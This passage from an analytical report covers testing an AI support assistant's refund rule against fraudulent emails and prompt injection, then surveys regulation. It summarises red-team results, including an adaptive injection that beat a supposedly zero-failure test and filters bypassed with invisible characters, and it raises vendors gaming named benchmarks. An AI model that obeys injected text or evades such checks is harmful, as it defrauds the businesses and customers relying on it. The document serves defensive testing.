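In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers put every question to every model six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each question in a family four times.

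The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when every attempt had to be right. The stricter measure also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

These rates don't carry over directly to the support assistant. Each question Kelly and colleagues wrote had already been answered wrongly by at least one model, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general. Nobody was attacking the models, either. But the results are relevant to the photo rule, because errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Among the nine best models, the 16-out-of-16 score ranged from 83% to 97% for text questions and from 64% to 89% for questions with images.

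When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family of four, it usually failed only one. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three had 11 wrong answers combined. A tester who had tried only those three would have thought the task was nearly solved.

### How many tests are enough

If a control fails in a share *p* of attempts, it holds in the remaining 1 − *p*. The chance that it holds *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, provided that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

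1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when no test fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, the shop would have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 tests. So after 300 clean tests, it can reject a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper limit after *n* clean tests is close to 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p*, using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

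| Tests with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten tests without a failure are therefore compatible with an assistant that fails a quarter of the time. The rule of three gives 30% for ten tests, which is slightly too high, but it works well for about 30 or more tests.

Each failure raises the upper bound on the true failure rate. Suppose the shop runs 200 tests and the assistant fails four of them. The observed rate is 2%, but the 95% range for the true rate, using the standard Wilson interval, runs from about 0.8% to 5.0%. The result doesn't establish a true rate below 3%, because an assistant with a 3% rate would fail four or fewer of the 200 tests about 28% of the time.

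To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the shop needs 299 tests with no failures, 473 with one, or 773 with three. It should choose one of these plans before it starts. If it plans 299 tests, sees a failure and keeps testing until the numbers look better, it no longer has 95% confidence in the result.

### When attempts are not independent

All of these figures assume independent trials, which repeated runs of one email poorly approximate. If the shop sends the same email 300 times and the assistant refuses every time, the shop has learned a lot about how the assistant responds to that email, but almost nothing about how it would respond to a different one.

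*Humanity's First Exam* shows how far off the formula can be. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try. If its errors had been independent, it would have got 16 in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from those it got right only sometimes.

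Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of tests. If the shop runs *n* tests in groups of *m* similar ones, and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, the tests are equivalent to about *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Suppose the shop sends 30 emails ten times each and the correlation between repeats is 0.5. Its 300 tests are then equivalent to about 55 independent ones.

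Testing new wordings provides more information than repeating the same ones. For the 12 best models, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.20 between questions in the same family. Even at 0.20, a set of 400 emails made up of 100 situations in four wordings each would provide about as much information as 250 independent tests. The correlation could be higher for attacks than for harmless questions, since a trick that works in one wording may well work in another, but when tests are limited, most should still be varied rather than repeated.

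Repeated attacks also violate the assumption that attempts are independent. VentureBeat describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, in which the model operated a computer through its screen. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have had a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The measured rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, probably because some test situations were much harder to attack than others.

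The error can also go the other way. A fraudster who learns from each refusal may make the 20th email much more likely to succeed than the first. When a vendor's update makes the model easier to fool, it affects every email that day, so a cluster of losses can follow a month of good results.

### Published failure rates

AI developers report their own failure rates for prompt injection, often in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Several outlets have relayed figures from 2026. Digital Applied (2026) summarises the card for Claude Fable 5, and *Prompt Injection Robustness* covers Claude Mythos Preview. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives October results for OpenAI.

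| Model | Setting and number of attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Operating a computer, one attempt | 0.43% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
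| Claude Mythos Preview | Using a web browser | 0.68%, or 1 in 148 (0% with safeguards) | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | Indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |

Models have become much harder to attack. On the computer-use test, the success rate for a single attack attempt fell by a factor of about 40 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

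The setting matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment, but most attacks eventually succeeded in another. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones, where the attacker's text is in outside material the model reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model. The shop should pay more attention to the figure for indirect attacks, because its assistant reads strangers' emails. If each malicious email had an independent 2.87% chance of success, a fraudster would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

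Some of these results are imprecise because the samples are small. One success in 148 attacks gives a 95% range of about 0.1% to 3.7% for the true success rate. If the result of zero successes with safeguards came from the same 148 attacks, the true rate could still be as high as 2%.

None of the tests in the table involved refunds or photos of kettles. The shop can use published rates to choose between models, preferably by looking up the card for the exact model its vendor runs, but it can't treat them as its own assistant's failure rate. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, similarly say that a banking chatbot needs test attacks about banking. They also warn against comparing different applications on success rate alone.

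### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to this arithmetic is that attackers aren't limited to the shop's test set. A clean result shows that the assistant resists attacks like those in the test, but a capable fraudster will look for different ones.

In the outside test of Claude Code's automatic checks, none of 720 attacks succeeded, which by the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.4%. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a new attack that worked about 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. Both results can be correct because the first test covered 72 known scenarios, and repeating those scenarios could not show how often a new attack would succeed.

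Defences that do well in their original tests often fail against attacks tailored to them. In 2025, researchers tailored attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them, although the original tests had found very few successful attacks. Srivastava and colleagues cite work in which attacks disguised with techniques such as invisible characters got past widely used filters up to 100% of the time.

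Failing a fixed test is informative, even though the objection is right about what a pass means, because an assistant that fails against well-known attacks will also fail against new ones. Fixed tests are also the only practical way to notice that an assistant has become worse since last month, because the attacks stay the same while the model changes. They need to be combined with attacks by a skilled person who is free to adapt, and with controls outside the model that limit the loss when an attack works.

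The shop can also limit the number of attempts an attacker gets, which is often easier than reducing the failure rate. With a 1% failure rate, a fraudster who can send 100 emails has a 63% chance of success. If the mail software passes an order to staff after two rejected claims, the chance on that order is 2%, and the fraudster would have to make more purchases to get more attempts.

### A written test for the support assistant

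The shop can now set a pass mark for its photo rule. The figures are again invented, but most shops could estimate their own from past records.

Suppose about 200 emails a month claim damage that the photo doesn't show. Some are fraudulent, and others come from customers who attached the wrong picture. The shop is willing to lose $200 a month to wrongly paid claims. Each one can cost up to $50, so it can tolerate four a month. Four out of 200 is a failure rate of 2%:

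tolerable rate = tolerable monthly loss ÷ (monthly attempts × loss per failure) = 200 ÷ (200 × 50) = 2%

The shop uses $50 rather than its average refund of $20 because a fraudster would probably ask for the maximum. If the number of such emails grew to 800 a month and the shop still wanted to lose no more than $200, the tolerable rate would fall to 0.5%, and the shop would need about 600 clean tests instead of 150.

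The quickest way to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2% is to run 149 tests with no failures. But a good assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass that test only 47% of the time. If the shop runs 400 tests and allows up to three failures, the confidence is still 95%, and the good assistant passes 86% of the time. The longer test is better because the shop can automate it.

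| Part | What the shop writes down |
|---|---|
| Rule under test | The assistant pays for a damaged item only if the photo shows the damage |
| Attack set | 400 emails with photos that don't show the claimed damage. Half also try to influence the model, for example by saying that a manager has approved the refund. |
| Honest set | 200 emails with photos of real damage |
| Number of runs | Each email once, then 20 more times for any attack email that succeeds |
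| Pass mark | At most three of the 400 attack emails lead to a payment, none of those three succeeds in more than five of its 20 repeats, and at least 190 of the 200 honest customers get their money |
| Adaptive test | A hired tester who knows the standing instructions has two days to get an unsupported claim paid |
| Full retest | Before launch and after any change to the model, its settings, the standing instructions or the tools |
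| Small retest | 50 attack emails every Monday |
| Monitoring | Staff check the photo behind every automatic damage refund within a week |
| Action | After four wrongly paid claims in any four weeks, switch off automatic damage refunds within 15 minutes and pass them to staff until the assistant passes a full retest |

The test needs the honest set because an assistant that refused every claim would score perfectly on the attack set. Repeating each email separates occasional mistakes from tricks that work reliably. An email that works once in 21 attempts is part of the ordinary failure rate, but a fraudster could share one that works every time with friends, so the shop should fix that weakness even if the overall result is good.

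The emails should resemble the shop's real ones and include every language its customers use. Srivastava and colleagues describe a Chinese test set that uncovered weaknesses English ones had missed. Each email should describe a separate situation, so that the 400 tests are as close to independent as possible.

Scoring is simple because the shop only has to check its payment log to see whether the assistant requested a payment. By contrast, Kelly and colleagues had to use another AI model to grade written answers, and a later check suggested that about 3% of the answers that model had marked wrong were defensible.

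The shop must not discard a failed test and repeat it until the assistant passes. An assistant with a true failure rate of 2% has a 4% chance of passing one test by luck, but about a 34% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Programmers could also make the test unreliable without meaning to, by adding a line to the standing instructions for each email that got through. The shop should therefore retest with emails that the programmers haven't seen. Kelly and colleagues took a similar precaution by publishing only 112 of their 544 questions.

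The adaptive test has no percentage pass mark, because a tester's success rate depends on skill and luck. If the tester finds an email that works more than half the time, staff keep handling damage refunds until the shop has fixed the problem. The shop then adds every successful email to the attack set.

### Retesting and monitoring

Changes made by the vendor are the hardest to notice. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A customer could therefore be using a different model without having changed any code. The shop should ask its vendor for a fixed version of the model and advance notice of its retirement, and it should record which version handled each email.

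Changing a model's settings can matter as much as changing the model. Many models let developers choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers, and a shop might reduce this to save money. On Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure, lowering reasoning effort from high to low cut Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 80.5% to 63.1%, although two other Gemini 4 models scored about the same at both levels. Nobody could have predicted Carbon's drop from the other two models' results, so a settings change should trigger the full retest.

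The Monday test is meant to catch unannounced changes. With 50 emails, it has about a 99% chance of producing at least one failure if the failure rate has risen to 10%, and about a 78% chance if it has risen to 3%. Even when the rate is still an acceptable 0.5%, about 22% of weekly tests will produce at least one failure, so a single failure should lead to a full retest rather than an immediate shutdown.

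Monitoring can catch attacks that nobody thought to test for. Suppose the assistant pays about 100 damage claims a week. A staff member can check all the photos in under 20 minutes, at ten seconds each. Checking refunds afterwards is easier than approving each one in advance because customers don't have to wait, but the shop has already paid by the time anyone notices a mistake.

The trigger of four wrongly paid claims in four weeks was calculated in the same way as the pass mark. With 200 unsupported claims a month, an assistant with a failure rate of 0.5% would reach four in only about 2% of months. At the tolerable limit of 2%, it would reach four in 57% of months, and at 5%, in 99%. Switching off automatic damage refunds would give staff about 14 more cases a day, so the shop can accept an occasional false alarm.

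Staff can only count the failures they can see. A convincing fake photo of a broken kettle would pass the assistant, the Monday test and the weekly check. To estimate the losses from such fakes, the shop could ask a random sample of customers to return the damaged item at the shop's expense, and compare what arrives with the photos.

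## When is a generic list enough, and who should set the detail?

A shop whose AI assistant pays refunds has good reason to write 600 test emails. If the shop also uses AI to suggest subject lines for its newsletter, a generic checklist is probably enough for that tool. Organisations tend to have many more tools of the second kind. When the details do matter, current rules mostly leave the company running the system to set them.

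### The case for a generic list

A company with 200 AI applications can use one list to require that each has a named owner, a company login and an off switch, and staff can check all 200 in a few weeks. ETSI (2025), a European standards body, broke 13 principles for AI security into 72 items that a company can track. Answering every item separately for 200 applications would mean 14,400 entries, but some items, such as a training programme or a policy for reporting security flaws, need only one answer for the whole company.

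General wording also lasts longer. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the December 2025 version of those principles, includes the 2023 edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning in its reading list. NIST had already replaced that edition, and NIST (2026) released another draft in November 2026, this time focused on attacks against AI agents. The reading list is out of date, but ETSI's instruction to analyse threats and keep the analysis current still makes sense.

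Buyers benefit when vendors answer the same questions. If the shop is choosing between four suppliers of support software and each describes its security differently, it can't easily compare them. A common questionnaire makes the gaps visible, but a buyer should still ask for recent test results that support the most important answers.

A shop with 12 employees may have nobody who could write a threat model, so its realistic alternative to a generic list is often no list. Cyber Essentials shows that a government can write a short list such firms can follow, even if the list's effect on incidents is uncertain.

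### What detail costs

Security reviews take staff time, and slow ones can also reduce oversight. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) summarises interviews that the cloud company AWS held with 154 executives. Some of their organisations still used review processes designed for six-month IT projects. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, so security staff don't know about the tool. AWS sells AI services and benefits from faster approvals, but the problem is plausible.

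Exact rules also become outdated, as the US tax authority's password rule did. Someone has to be responsible for each rule and review it, so every added detail creates future work.

Vendors may also optimize for a named test rather than for security. Suppose a regulator required support assistants to resist 95% of a published set of 1,000 malicious emails. Vendors would train and filter against those emails, and their scores would rise even if new attacks remained just as easy. A secret test set that changes regularly would help, but somebody would have to pay for it.

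### Sorting 200 applications

This estimate uses invented figures, which an organisation could replace with its own. If writing, enforcing and testing specific controls for one application takes 80 hours, and upkeep takes four hours a month, each application needs 128 hours in the first year. For 200 applications, the total is 25,600 hours, or 16 full-time staff at 1,600 hours each.

Few companies would pay for that, and they don't need to. They can sort the applications first, using four questions:

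- Can anyone outside the company put text in front of the model?
- What private data can it reach?
- What can it pay, change, delete or send without a person's approval?
- How much damage could it do before somebody noticed?

Suppose 140 applications can do little harm, 45 can see some private data or take actions that are easy to undo, and 15 could do serious harm. The middle group shares five templates, such as one for all tools that search internal documents.

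| Work in the first year | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort every application | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Low harm: apply the generic list | 140 | 2 | 280 |
| Write shared templates | 5 | 80 | 400 |
| Medium harm: adapt a template | 45 | 20 | 900 |
| Serious harm: full specific controls | 15 | 128 | 1,920 |
| **Total** | | | **3,700** |

Sorting reduces the work by 86%, to between two and three full-time staff. The saving depends mostly on how many applications are in the last group. If 25 of the medium-harm applications belonged there instead, the total would be 6,400 hours, or four full-time staff.

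A rough break-even calculation can help with borderline cases. At $75 an hour, full treatment costs $9,600 in the first year, which is too much for a tool that could lose the company at most $2,000 a year. For a tool with a 10% yearly chance of a $300,000 loss, the expected loss is $30,000 a year, so specific controls pay for themselves if they cut it by about a third. Nobody has good data on how large the cut would be, so a manager has to judge whether a third is plausible. If a programmer can add a refund limit in an afternoon, the shop should add one without doing the calculation.

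Some companies already sort this way. Markovic describes a classification tree at the Brazilian bank Bradesco that sorts uses by whether they involve personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination leads to a risk level and a set of controls. Those three criteria would miss the important fact that strangers can write to the support assistant.

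Sorting can also go wrong if a company doesn't know about some of its tools, or if it rates an application as low-harm because of a control that nobody has tested. It should therefore sort applications by what they could do if their controls failed. Two harmless tools can be dangerous together, for instance if one summarises strangers' emails and passes the summary to another that can edit customer accounts. ETSI's standard requires an inventory that includes the connections between components, which would help the company find such pairs. The company should also sort a tool again whenever the tool gains a new data source or power.

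### Three ways to set the detail

Regulators and standards bodies could leave the detail to each company, set it themselves, or share the work. The table shows what each arrangement might mean for the shop's refund tool.

| Arrangement | What the rule might require | What the shop decides |
|---|---|---|
| Required process | Analyse the threats to each AI system, choose controls, test them and record the reasons | Whether to have a refund limit, and how high |
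| Short list of exact controls | A person approves any payment above $100 | Nothing, unless it wants a lower limit |
| Shared baseline that each deployer adapts | Software outside the model limits every payment, and someone tests the limit monthly. The limit is $100 unless the company records a reason to change it. | The size of the limit |

The best argument for requiring only a process is that the company knows its own system. The shop needed its refund records to choose $50, and no regulator has those. The same requirement also works for a hospital's booking agent, which pays no refunds.

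But a company can follow the process and still choose weak controls, especially when other people would suffer the harm. ETSI tells operators to choose controls on several grounds, including cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". If the assistant gives a customer's address to a violent former partner, the shop's risk tolerance is irrelevant, because the customer bears most of the harm and was not consulted. A regulator who relies on process therefore needs to set minimum requirements for preventing harm to outsiders, and to see test results as well as risk assessments.

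A short list of exact controls is much easier to follow and check. The designers of Cyber Essentials could trace each of their five controls to real attacks, and an assessor doesn't have to argue with a company about what "appropriate" means.

Supporters of such a list have to show that they know which controls belong on it. Even in ordinary IT, a review of the evidence found no support for making particular controls compulsory, and there is much less data on AI. A $100 limit is also too high for a shop that sells kettles and too low to be useful for a wholesaler whose average order is $3,000. A list could avoid this problem by including only controls that suit almost every system, such as requiring a second proof of identity from administrators and keeping live database passwords away from coding agents. These controls would address failures like those at Paradox.ai and Replit, but do little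 about prompt injection.

With a shared baseline, specialists can write the threat, the point of enforcement and the test once, and each company supplies its own numbers. More than 30 security chiefs did something similar for AI agents in 2026, meeting weekly and turning their shared advice into a toolkit (Damore, 2026, *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI*).

Under this arrangement, companies can fill in the blanks carelessly or remove whatever they find inconvenient, and a small firm may not know what to write. Default values solve much of this problem, because a firm that does nothing still gets a reasonable setting and a firm that weakens the setting leaves a record. NIST's draft overlays have few defaults so far. Vendors could also help by selling refund tools that have a limit of zero until the customer sets a limit.

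A baseline with defaults looks like the best arrangement for systems that can do serious harm, with a short, exact list as the minimum for all other systems. This judgement is based on incentives and workload. No study appears to have compared the three arrangements.

### What current rules require

None of the main rules for companies that deploy AI fixes a short list of exact controls. Most require or recommend a process.

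**The UK code and the ETSI standard.** The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for AI security in January 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains that ETSI's standard builds on this code. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard, but adoption doesn't make it compulsory for companies.

The shop would count as a "system operator" under the ETSI standard, and probably as a "developer" too, because it built software around the vendor's model. It would have to keep an inventory, analyse threats, test before launch, and give the assistant only the permissions it needs. The standard does not set a refund limit, a failure rate or a testing interval.

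In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Operators "shall" log what the system and its users do, but only "should" analyse the logs, so the shop could meet the requirement with a record of refunds that nobody reads. Testing before launch is also required, but the testers don't have to be independent. ETSI publishes examples and an assessment guide separately, so an assessor has more to work with than the standard alone.

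The UK may add binding duties later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on 19 October 2026, would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen. Secondary legislation and consultation would follow. Better incident data could show which controls should be compulsory, whichever arrangement the government prefers.

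**NIST's Cyber AI Profile** is a shared baseline, though a very general one. It adds advice about AI to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and organisations choose their own priorities from it. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) was released as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and was open for comment until 30 January 2026. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but in early December that year the preliminary draft still appeared to be the latest.

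The profile is voluntary and covers everything from chatbots to recommendation engines. Only one of its three areas concerns the security of AI systems themselves; the others are using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Even so, the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) that regulators and people suing after a breach may come to treat it as a benchmark for reasonable security. Companies would then have a legal reason to tick off its items, much as they do for the older framework under Ohio's statute.

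**Article 15 of the EU AI Act** requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attackers, with security measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. The duty falls mainly on providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing credit, so the shop's support assistant is probably not covered.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the law firm VdA says the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

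European standards are meant to supply the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that companies following the standard meet the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The first AI Act standard covers quality management, which is another process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard in July, and Digital Policy Alert reports that it took effect on 14 October.

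The cybersecurity standard is less advanced. Under the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a provider uses the system's circumstances to identify its vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then chooses measures and tests them. The drafters promise "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, and include a section on acceptance criteria for tests. These criteria could make the draft more specific than ETSI's standard. However, providers can substitute other measures when a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if they justify the choice in writing. About one of the twelve pages on measures covers threats specific to generative AI. Ordinary IT security is outside the draft's scope, so a provider who relied on the draft alone could overlook an old test account with a weak password.

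DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's page for the draft, shows that public comments closed on 15 July, and no final version appears to have followed. DIN sells the English draft from €149.80, which a bank can easily afford but is a nuisance for a small firm that only wants to know what the law expects.

The EU's experience also shows the difficulty of letting standards bodies set the detail. Work on other AI Act standards ran late, and the bodies shortened their procedures. According to the law firm CMS, critics say that a smaller drafting group weakens consensus. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November to make the process more transparent. If a standard can determine what counts as compliance, people outside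 the drafting committee have a fair claim to know who wrote it and why.

**Insurance.** Insurers can demand exact controls in their contracts, but they usually rely on questionnaires, some of which now include questions about AI. A vague question can lead to a cancelled policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer. The firm had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers alleged that the firm used it only for the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. If the shop tells an insurer that it "limits AI permissions", it should attach the settings and the latest test results.

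Exclusions are blunter. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. These policies cover matters such as injury, property damage and libel, so an exclusion could apply if the assistant defamed a customer. Stolen refunds would normally fall under crime or cyber cover, if the shop has any. Because this type of exclusion depends on whether generative AI was involved in the harm, a company with well-tested controls loses the same cover as one with none. Insurers would give companies a much better reason to improve if they offered cover on condition that the company passed a specific test.

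### Frontier developers

Detailed outside scrutiny is easier to justify for companies that build the most advanced models, because there are few of them, they can afford specialists, and a failure could harm people far beyond their customers. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Both deadlines implement the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Neither measure covers how a shop should limit its refund tool, though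 audits of a model's developer could eventually give the shop better information about the model it rents.
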